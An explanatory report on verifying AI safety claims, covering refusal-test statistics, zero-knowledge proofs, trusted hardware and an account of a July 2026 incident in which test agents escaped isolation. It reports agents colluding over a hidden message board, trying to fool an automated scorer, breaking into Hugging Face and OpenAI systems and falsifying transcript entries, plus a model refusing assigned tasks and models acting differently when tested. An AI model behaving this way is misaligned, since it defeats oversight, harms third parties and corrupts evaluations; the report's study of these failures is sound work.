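One model refused to do the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It usually refused through the tool for submitting flags, with messages such as "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", and it called this tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Someone who saw only the scores would have mistaken these refusals for a lack of skill. Other models gave up partway and asked an absent user for help. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to "high", so a record of the settings would have misrepresented what the models did.

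The study could not show how many more tasks the first model would have solved if it had cooperated. The researchers only spot-checked the statements the other model found. This search cost about £300 for 90 failed attempts and ten statements. At the same rate, searching all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £21,000, though successful attempts were usually shorter and would cost less.

In a refusal test, a similar fault could make a model look safer than it is. Suppose the service times out on 15 of the 500 requests and the scoring script counts an empty answer as a refusal. A model that refused only 475 requests would then score 490. The regulator can avoid this mistake by having two people read and score all 500 answers separately, then compare their results.

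### How well developers support their claims

Developers usually publish a model card, a short document that describes a model and its test results. *From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, 2026) examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. Mahule rated how well each claim was supported on a three-point scale aligned with the OECD's approach to AI policy. Of all the claims, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% had no support. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported.

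The real uncertainty is probably larger than Mahule's interval of 33.5% to 42.8%. That interval is almost exactly what one would calculate for 412 independent claims, but the claims come from only 92 documents, and a carefully written document probably supports most of its claims well. The ratings depend on what the rater accepts as good support, and the published abstract gives no measure of how often different raters agreed. The sample also doesn't represent what the largest companies publish about their closed models.

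In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether outsiders could check a claim using only the information released with it. Of 61 claims from 12 model creators, 21% could be checked this way, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and a lack of access to what the tester had used. A claim that fails either study's standard may still be true.

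### The margin of error

Even a complete record of a sound test leaves some uncertainty, because 500 requests are only a sample. If they are a random sample of dangerous requests, the standard error of a 98% refusal rate is

√(0.98 × 0.02 / 500) ≈ 0.63 percentage points.

The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 1.2 points, which gives a range of 96.8% to 99.2%. This formula is rough when there are so few failures, and an exact method gives 96.4% to 99.0%. The model may therefore comply with one to almost four in every hundred dangerous requests.

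A perfect score also doesn't rule out failures. As with random checks of a training run, a tester who sees no failures in 300 independent trials can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. With 500 trials, the limit is about 0.6%. If users sent 100,000 dangerous requests a month, a failure rate of 0.6% would mean 600 harmful answers.

These calculations assume that the requests are independent. If the developer wrote 50 requests and reworded each one ten times, and the model responds the same way to all ten versions, the sample is effectively 50 requests and the margin grows to 3.9 points. The regulator can notice this only by reading the requests.

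Small differences between models are also hard to confirm. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) is mainly about whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but it also examines 64 differences between published accuracy scores. About 23% were too small or too close to the limit to verify. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions, none of the three differences was clear.

Records of individual answers can make such comparisons more precise. Suppose one model refuses 490 of the 500 requests and another refuses 484. If only the totals are known, a gap this large would arise by chance about 23% of the time. But if the second model failed on the same ten requests as the first and on six more, then the first model did better on all six requests where the two differed. This would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

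### Picking the best result

The margin of error assumes that the developer reports whatever result it gets. Suppose it tests the model on ten independent samples of 500 requests and reports only the best score. The highest of ten values from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the developer gains about

1.54 × 0.63 ≈ 1 percentage point

without changing the model. Repeating the same 500 requests may gain it less. If the model nearly always refuses some of them and nearly always answers the others, its score will hardly vary between runs. A developer that reported all ten samples would have a more precise result, because the margin for 5,000 requests is only 0.4 points.

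Developers can also choose among harnesses, scoring rules and benchmarks, and the cases of Astra and Sol suggest that these choices can matter far more than luck. Outside testers could reveal their effect, but Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

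Outside testers may also need the developer's permission to publish. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Readers therefore need to know who could have blocked a result. *Audit Cards* (2025) notes that most existing regulations and frameworks lack guidance on rigorous reporting.

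### Whether the test was relevant

The regulator could confirm every entry in the record and still not know whether the developer chose the right 500 requests. Stanford HAI, a research institute, advises policymakers to ask what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence there is that the test supports the claim. Here the developer claims that its model refuses dangerous requests, but it may have tested only short, direct ones in English. Suppose real users disguise half of their dangerous requests, and the model refuses 70% of those and 98% of the rest. Its refusal rate in use is then 84%, even though the 98% test score is accurate.

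When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model never went beyond its authorised target in a new test, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond it 48% of the time. OpenAI had designed the test in response to a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. This looks like a large improvement on a failure that OpenAI already knew about. But the test covers only situations where a model faces a difficult or impossible task, and even a complete log of it would contain no evidence about situations that nobody thought to include.

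A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share *q* of the test requests and refuses all of them, but refuses only a share *r* of the rest. Its score is

q + (1 − q)r.

If *q* is 90% and *r* is 80%, the model scores 98%. It would refuse only 80% of requests from real users, which it does not mistake for a test. Every entry in the test record would still be genuine. The regulator could look for such a gap by comparing the test with logs of similar requests from real users. If the refusal rates match, the model is less likely to be treating tests differently, but the comparison depends on finding requests that are similar enough.

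METR observed that Sol reasoned about the test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. METR was still reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR argues that testers need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell such a model from a well-behaved one.

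*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues more generally that behavioural tests cannot verify certain claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. The paper compares the claims in 21 laws and other governance documents with the evidence verifiers can obtain. It checks only four of the 21 against the original legal text, and acknowledges that its comparison partly reflects a view of what verifiers ought to be able to supply. It also says that its argument would be weakened if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without examining a model's internal workings, or if methods that do examine them were no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling an aligned model from one that hides its aims.

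## Proofs and trusted hardware for claims about closed models

To reproduce the 500 answers, the regulator has to ask for the weights. A commercial developer has good reason to refuse, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, sell it or strip out its safety training. The regulator may also need to keep its requests secret, because a developer that sees them in advance can train the model to refuse exactly those 500.

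Engineers have worked on three ways around this: a mathematical proof that the committed model gave the answers, a chip that runs the test where neither side can interfere, and spot checks on the model's internal numbers.

### Turning a model into equations

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets a verifier check that a committed model gave a certain answer without seeing the weights. Kroll and colleagues wanted to use the same kind of proof for the visa lottery, but running a language model takes far more computation than a lottery draw.

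The prover first breaks the model down into additions and multiplications and writes an equation for each. Take a toy model with two secret weights that computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If p and q are the two products, the equations are

p − w₁x₁ = 0

q − w₂x₂ = 0

y − p − q = 0

If all three hold, and the weights match the published commitment, then y is the right answer. A verifier who checked the equations one by one would need the weights and as much computation as running the model. The prover therefore encodes all the values as polynomials, so that every equation holds only if a single polynomial identity does. The prover commits to the polynomials, and the verifier tests the identity at a random point.

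Checking one point is enough because two different polynomials of degree d agree at d points at most. If the degree is ten million and the verifier picks the point at random from 2²⁵⁴ numbers, a false identity passes with a probability below 1 in 10⁶⁹. The prover also mixes in random terms so that the few values it reveals contain no information about the weights.

Some steps in a model are neither sums nor products. Many models, for example, set negative numbers to zero. To prove that a number was negative, the prover has to break it into bits or look it up in a table, which takes many more equations. Dongxin Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), reports a measured overhead of 110 to 190 times for each non-linear step of this kind, and claims to prove that better engineering cannot reduce it much.

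### Proving a test score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to whole evaluations. (A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no back-and-forth between the two parties.) To claim a certain average error on N questions, the developer publishes

(Π, H(W), (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|).

Here W stands for the weights, f(xᵢ) for the model's answer to question i, and yᵢ for the correct answer. Π is a proof that covers every answer and the calculation of the average. The procedure runs as follows:

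1. The developer converts the model into a standard file format and compiles it into equations. This produces a large proving key, which the developer needs to make proofs, and a small verification key for everyone else.
2. The developer runs the model on the test questions in the ordinary way and keeps the inputs and outputs.
3. For each question it computes a proof, with the weights as a secret input and the question as a public one. The proof includes the hash of the weights.
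4. It combines the proofs and publishes them with the score.
5. Later, a user who doubts that the same model is still in service can demand a proof for an answer they received. A developer that cannot produce one with the same hash has failed the challenge.

The user gets the answer immediately and the proof afterwards, so proving does not slow down the service. A successful challenge covers only the challenged answer. Users who want some assurance about the rest have to challenge answers at random, much as a verifier samples segments of a training run.

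In step 4, the developer can bundle the proofs, but the bundle includes the model's answers. For the refusal test, publishing it would reveal the ten answers that the model should have refused to give. The developer could instead make another proof that checks all the others and outputs only the score. This keeps the answers private, but it also prevents anyone else from using them to calculate figures that the developer chose not to report. South and colleagues give the example of a facial-recognition system that has good overall accuracy but does much better on white and male faces.

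The developer also has to prove that the model's outputs were scored correctly. Checking whether a model identified a handwritten digit correctly takes very little computation, but scoring refusals may involve using another language model to recognise them, and the developer would then have to prove that model's computation too.

### What proofs cost

South and colleagues measured the time to prove a single output for several small models:

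| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of sequence model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

The image generator has four times as many parameters as nanoGPT but takes a twentieth of the time to prove, because proving time depends on how many operations a model performs. Memory was a tighter limit than time, since the prover has to hold the proving key. The prover does nearly all of the work, and the proof for nanoGPT is only 0.7 megabytes.

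Each token a language model generates requires one of these proofs. If each of the 500 answers were 100 tokens long, nanoGPT would need 50,000 proofs, which would take one machine 4.4 years. Many machines could share the work, because the ordinary run has already produced every token, so each proof can start before the previous one is finished.

Proofs designed for language models are much faster. zkLLM, a system from 2024, produces proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters in about 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of zkLLM's public code on Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which is 28,000 times the size of nanoGPT. One proof took 388.3 seconds on a machine with a single consumer graphics card, and checking it took 2.36 seconds.

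At that speed, 500 proofs would take about 54 hours, if one proof can cover a request and its whole answer. A developer could accept that for a release test, but it would be too slow for every message in a chat service. Proofs would take longer for the leading models. The open model in Horace He's experiment with a prompt about Richard Feynman had 235 billion parameters, 18 times as many as the largest model zkLLM handled, and models that reason at length produce far longer outputs.

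*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, slightly overstates the case when it describes these proofs as requiring trust only in mathematics. The commitment scheme that South and colleagues use depends on a file of public parameters, and anyone who kept the secret number used to generate it could forge proofs. Many people usually generate the file together, so that one honest participant is enough to prevent this. The verifier also relies on the software that turned the model into equations. Those equations describe a slightly rounded copy of the model, so if the model scores a refusal and a compliant answer almost equally, the proof and the live service could give different results.

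A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the regulator, but it doesn't hide the regulator's requests from the developer, which has to run the model on them. The regulator can hold the requests back until the developer has committed to its weights, but it can use them only once, because the developer could train its next model on them.

### A chip that both sides trust

A trusted execution environment protects both secrets. It is an isolated part of a processor, and the owner of the machine cannot read or change what is inside as long as the chip works as designed. A test would go like this:

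1. The developer and the regulator agree on a test program, and both inspect its code.
2. The operator loads the program into the isolated environment. The chip computes a hash of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is the attestation.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed program.
4. The developer sends the weights and the regulator sends the requests, both encrypted so that only the program inside the chip can read them.
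5. The program runs the model, scores the answers, and outputs a signed report with the score and the hashes of the weights, the requests and the program.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposed tests of this kind for cases in which the model's provider and the auditor do not trust each other. Their prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. In late 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and the company Mithril Security had published a prototype of hardware-backed tools for AI governance.

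A trusted chip runs the model without having to build a proof, so the test takes little longer than usual. This is probably why companies have adopted trusted hardware sooner than proofs. *The Half-Life of Trust* (2026), an unreviewed technical note, calls trusted execution environments on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chips the main basis for verifiable inference at production scale.

In return, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, sometimes by attaching equipment to a machine in their possession. Anyone who extracts the signing key can sign a report about a test that never took place. A developer that runs the test in its own data centre has the access and the motive to do this, so the regulator would do better to require a machine run by an independent company.

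Rival states may have no manufacturer that both trust, so *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that doesn't need mutually trusted chips. Both sides need to trust only analogue components that are simple enough to inspect. For everything else, the design relies on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring. Its designers would replace the repeated computation with zero-knowledge proofs if these became practical.

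According to *The Half-Life of Trust*, a large enough quantum computer could work out the keys used to sign attestations, and software updates can't replace those keys because manufacturers fuse them into the chips. Someone with such a computer could forge a report and date it 2026. This wouldn't affect a check that someone needs only today, but a regulator may need a release test ten years later. One precaution is to print the report's hash, or a log root that covers it, in a newspaper. A root with only digital signatures would offer less protection, since the same computer could forge many of the signature types in use now.

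### Checking a random path through the model

Anchuri and colleagues look for a cheaper check than a full proof. If two models give very different answers, their internal numbers must also differ somewhere, and a verifier might notice this from a small sample. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron j computes its value, or activation, from those of the neurons that feed into it:

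aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where the w's are weights and φ is a fixed non-linear function. The protocol has five steps:

1. After training, the developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. For each request, the server runs the model, builds a Merkle tree over all the activations, and sends the root with the answer.
3. The verifier replies with a random number. This number selects one neuron in the last layer, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
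4. The server reveals the activations and weights needed to recompute each neuron on this path, with proofs that they match the two commitments.
5. The verifier recomputes each neuron and rejects the answer if any value is wrong.

A simpler test checks single neurons anywhere in the network. Anchuri and colleagues found that it often missed a substituted model because related models differ mainly in their later layers, so a check in an early layer usually passes. A complete path includes the later layers and ends at the input, which the verifier already knows.

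For Llama-2-7B, the server committed to its activations in 5.8 milliseconds, not counting the time to run the model, while a zkLLM proof took 388.3 seconds. Checking the server's proof took about 12 milliseconds. That proof was larger than zkLLM's, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes.

One test checked whether the method can distinguish the base version of Llama-2-7B from the chat version that Meta fine-tuned from it. The weights of the two differ by only about 5% on average. Across 25 short texts, when a server ran one model and claimed to run the other, the recomputed values were off by at least 0.013, with a median of about 0.105. The verifier has to set its error limit below these values but above the rounding differences between machines that run the claimed model.

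Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge activations that would pass the test. They made some forgeries with gradient descent, the method developers use for training, and the smallest discrepancy in about 3.5 million path checks was 0.373. In another attack, they swapped the most and least likely tokens in the true model's output and adjusted the internal numbers to fit, and the discrepancy was never below 0.031. These results cover only particular attacks, and the researchers say stronger ones may exist.

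The formal guarantee covers only a server that runs a substantially different model. Security for language models against a server that can invent any answer and any activations is still an open problem. Such a server could alter one neuron in a layer of N, and a single random path would detect the change with a probability of at most 1/N. In Llama-2-7B, a typical layer passes on 4,096 numbers per token, so the probability is at most 0.024%. The verifier would need about 12,300 paths for 95% confidence. At 3.4 megabytes each, these would total about 42 gigabytes, three times the size of the model, and would reveal most of the weights to the verifier.

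Even a single path reveals some of the weights, which is a problem for a developer who wants to hide them. Anchuri and colleagues suggest ways to add zero-knowledge proofs to the protocol but have not implemented them.

The method therefore suits some claims much better than others. If a provider routinely answers customers with a cheaper model, repeated checks will expose the substitution, and the threat of a penalty may deter it. In the refusal test, a dishonest developer would more likely run the right model and replace ten bad answers with refusals, which the guarantee does not cover.

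### The three methods compared

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted hardware | Random paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | The committed model, in slightly rounded form, gave this output | The program with this hash ran on these weights and requests | The server did not use a substantially different model |
| What the verifier must trust | The cryptography, the public parameters, the software that writes the equations | The manufacturer, the physical security of the machine, the test program | The first commitment to the weights, and experiments on a few models |
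| Secrets protected | Weights | Weights and requests | Neither fully |
| Cost | Minutes per output for models with billions of parameters | Close to an ordinary run | Milliseconds per output, several megabytes of proof |
| Demonstrated on | Up to 13 billion parameters (zkLLM) | Llama 3.1 (*Attestable Audits*) | Llama-2-7B |
| Main weakness | Too slow for large models in daily use | A stolen key can sign anything | Small or targeted changes can escape |

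### The refusal test inside a chip

For the refusal test, the regulator and the developer would probably choose trusted hardware, because it protects both secrets and can handle a large model. Say the regulator writes 500 new requests, an independent company operates the machine, and the chip signs a report of 490 refusals. The report would support the six parts of the claim to different degrees:

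| Part of the claim | Does the signed report establish it? |
|---|---|
| The developer tested the model it now serves | Partly. The report contains the hash of the tested weights, but the public service would also have to run in attested hardware, with the same instructions and filters |
| The test ended before release | Yes, if someone publishes the report's hash with a reliable date |
| The answers came from that model under the stated settings | Yes, if the chip and the test program are sound |
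| The developer left out no run | For these requests, yes, if the regulator releases them for one run only. The developer may have run other tests |
| The scoring was right | Partly. The program applied the agreed rule, but the rule may be bad |
| The requests represent real use | No |

Logs and hashes could not establish the third part, but here the regulator can establish it without holding the weights. The fourth part also improves considerably, because the developer can't prepare for requests it has never seen.

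Secrecy can make the scoring harder to check. If the answers never leave the chip, nobody will notice an error such as counting timeouts as refusals. The regulator should therefore ask for a program that gives it the answers. It wrote the requests, so it loses nothing by this, and it can learn very little about the developer's weights from 500 answers.

### The encoded rule and the real aim

The designer of a proof has to replace the question people care about with one a computer can decide. For example, *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an AI agent attach a proof to an action before anyone carries it out, and that the receiving system reject any action without a valid proof. A person writes the rule in formal logic, and a compiler turns it into a formula that equals zero if the rule holds and is positive if it doesn't. The statement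 a = b becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

Imagine a company whose agent may pay an invoice only if the payment p equals the invoiced amount v and the approver's staff number c is 7 or 9. The formula is

(p − v)² + (c − 7)²(c − 9)².

If the agent pays 200 on an invoice for 200 with the approval of employee 9, the result is 0 and the system allows the payment. A payment of 210 gives 100, and approval by employee 8 gives 1, so the system would reject both. With a zero-knowledge proof, the agent could show that the result is 0 without revealing who approved the payment.

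The result is also zero if employee 9 approved the invoice without reading it, or if the invoice is fake. Gabbay writes that a certificate does not show that someone chose the policy wisely, that the compiler has no bugs, or that the proof system's parameters are sound. He adds that mathematics and cryptography alone cannot ensure that a rule serves its purpose. The scheme is at an early stage, and he plans to benchmark the resources the proofs would need.

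An invoice rule can be written as a formula, but nobody has a formula for a dangerous request or a real refusal. The refusal test therefore has to use a list of examples and a scoring program instead.

In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) object to the whole field on the basis of this kind of substitution. They argue that cryptographic and statistical verification methods share unexamined assumptions, which their designers need in order to turn a messy governance problem into a computation. In their view, the resulting systematic fallacies leave loopholes for dishonest developers and lead everyone else to trust a process that does not deserve it. They still want verification, but they want other disciplines to help design it and want it to include non-technical methods.

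The refusal test has several such loopholes, which a developer could exploit without breaking any cryptography or forging any records. South and colleagues assume that the benchmark is public, so a developer could train its model on the 500 requests and then truthfully prove that it refuses them. Anchuri and colleagues assume that the first commitment is to the right model. A commitment to weights also doesn't cover the filters and instructions around them, which the developer could loosen a day after the test.

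Defenders of verification mostly accept that the gap exists. South and colleagues wrote that a proof of an evaluation is only as useful as the evaluation itself. *Position* (2026), which proposes standard machine-readable documents about the risks of AI systems, concedes that attestations cannot fully prevent bad inputs, but argues that they make deception much harder and let people prove a false claim false rather than only dispute it. Suppose a developer has signed a statement that a model with a certain hash refused 490 requests, and a later audit of the same model and requests finds 480. The developer can no longer reply that the auditor tested another version. *Position* treats this as a minimum, to which regulators can add repeatable tests, outside audits and spot checks.

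*When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also recommends using several mechanisms at once, so that a cheater has to defeat all of them. It counts zero-knowledge proofs among the parts of the problem that engineers have already solved, but only where the volume of confidential data is low. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, stresses that these tools make credible rules for AI possible without requiring companies or states to expose their secrets. This is a serious advantage, because a developer that would never hand over its weights might agree to a test inside a chip. Without such tools, the regulator would often have to rely on the developer's word.

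The two sides therefore agree on much of what a proof establishes, but how people will interpret it is a harder question. A label such as "cryptographically verified: 98%" describes a result for one set of weights, one list of requests and one scoring rule. Customers who understand this are better off than they would be with an unsupported figure. But the proof makes matters worse if customers take the label to mean "safe", because the mathematics makes a narrow result seem more authoritative. Companies that advertise their results have an obvious interest in customers reading it that way.

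A regulator can close some of the loopholes with ordinary precautions. It can keep the requests secret, require the commitment to also cover the instructions and filters, and forbid the developer to advertise the score without the definition of "refusal" used to calculate it.

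## The Hugging Face incident reconstructed from agent records

Investigators of an accident can use only the records that exist, whereas the developer in the refusal test knows beforehand which 500 answers to keep. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models must exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of its production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

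Two reports on the incident appeared on 26 August, one of them by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. The three researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, though OpenAI drew on their findings for its own report.

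### Messages and transcripts

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them a copy of the agents' main message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most were file fragments, and sorting and reassembling the entries produced more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI also provided about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning text.

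Many messages were so terse that the investigators could understand them only by reading the transcript of the agent that wrote them. But a single transcript did not show what other agents did with a message. The investigators therefore traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them follow a plan from one agent to the next.

The reasoning text was the main evidence of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's report describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A log of network traffic might look much the same in either case. Reasoning text is an incomplete record of a model's motives, but the messages also supported Wijk and colleagues' conclusion, since by 10 July most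 of them were about ways to trick the scorer. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

OpenAI compared the tasks that agents discussed on the board with its own test results. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one, which suggests that agents turned to the board because their tasks had no honest solution. OpenAI could calculate this because it had kept the results for each task.

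### How complete the transcripts were

By early August, OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and could trace only a quarter of them. The transcripts that had looked most relevant covered a minority of the attack.

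OpenAI then used a simpler rule and collected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address, 1,196 in all. The investigators repeated their test on another 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had written them and six more to the responsible agent but not the action. They could not trace the remaining message. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in the dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of agent activity on the board.

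Most transcripts were missing small parts. Some ended too early, and others had a gap where the agent's working environment had reset and wiped its recent history. One agent noted in its reasoning that it had found messages it did not remember sending.

These estimates have a noticeable margin of error because the sample contains only 100 messages. If 99 of the 100 come from agents in the dataset, the 95% interval for the true share starts at about 94.6%, so "well over 95%" slightly overstates what the sample alone supports. For the 93 actions, the interval runs from about 86% to 97%. Using a separate method, the investigators estimated that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the result.

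The board provided an independent count of the agents involved, because it still held messages from agents whose transcripts were missing. But an agent that joined the attack without using the board would be absent from both the board and the transcripts. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the same internal system. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate plausible but did not examine it closely. The dataset is therefore nearly complete as a record of the board, but it is less certain to be so as a record of everything the agents did.

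The investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July, in which an agent discovered a previous message board. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the system that hosted this board, and it told Wijk and colleagues that the change had erased the messages. OpenAI wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old system's storage. Both statements can be true if the new system started empty, but the investigators did not see the old messages.

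### Estimated times and altered entries

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for instance by checking a clock. If an agent saw the time tₐ at step a and t_b at step b, they estimated the time of a step k in between as

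t = tₐ + (k − a) / (b − a) × (t_b − tₐ).

For example, if an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160, the estimate for step 120 is 14:10. The formula treats every step as equally long, so one slow program can make the estimate inaccurate.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from the others. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the method works best where there are many of them. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were off by at most a few minutes. The estimates are accurate enough to chart how the attack grew from hour to hour, but not always to determine which of two agents made a discovery first. Storing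 a timestamp with every action would have added only about eight bytes per action.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small in scale and easy to spot.

OpenAI said it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. They were less sure about the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board but could not rule it out. They might have been able to if an outside party had held regular hashes of the board's contents.

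### Why AI agents did most of the reading

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. If the average was only two million, the whole set would contain 2.6 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read it.

The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They made twelve searches of the full set of records, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. For each stretch of text, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators checked what they could by hand. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and they used about $400,000 worth of its computing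 services in six days.

The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had no time to read much of the output from several searches. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, which the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

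The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

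Sol was also an awkward choice of reader because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they could not rule out deception and were not confident they would have noticed it. They also worried that reading about agents helping one another might encourage Sol to do the same.

Errors of this kind most weaken findings that something did not happen. The search for agents that tried to warn people found between three and six that considered it and none that did. An investigator who reads a wrongly flagged passage can discard it, but nobody looks at a passage the model failed to flag. Future investigators could plant known examples in the transcripts to measure how many the model misses. They could also repeat the search with another developer's model. If that model's weights were public, they could run it on the company's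 own machines and would not have to send confidential transcripts outside the company.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. They are less confident in their account of this incident than in their accounts of simpler ones. But without AI agents, they could not have carried out a similar investigation in the time they had.

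### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had evidence of the agents' behaviour weeks before they reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report, an internal team saw an agent using a message board around 26 May, and also agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents communicating through an improvised board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

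Another alert followed on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had caused an outage in an internal system. This time responders found that someone or something had gained administrator rights over the system. They took it offline, and the company made changes to block the agents' methods. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the next day agents set up a new board.

OpenAI writes that the board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time. But responders had identified a board more than a week earlier. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) counts the May sighting among several missed chances to spot what was going on.

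Better transcripts would not have solved this problem, because the staff who saw the signs already had enough data to know that agents were communicating. A record of who let the test continue on 27 June and why, like the decision records Ojewale and colleagues propose, would have helped more. A responder who read it on 5 July would have learned that agents had already been using a board and that colleagues had judged it harmless.

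OpenAI's records also contained evidence that nobody had examined closely enough. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning text from millions of earlier runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that led to the research model. Agents had also shared more significant information through improvised channels as one training run went on.

OpenAI now plans to monitor the reasoning and actions of every model connected to tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags concerning activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under this rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have had to justify letting the test continue.

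OpenAI says that its new monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI already knew what to look for, and it says it used hindsight to make its reviews of past runs better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A new kind of incident would be harder to catch. Someone would also have had to act on the alert in time.

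### How two companies connected their cases

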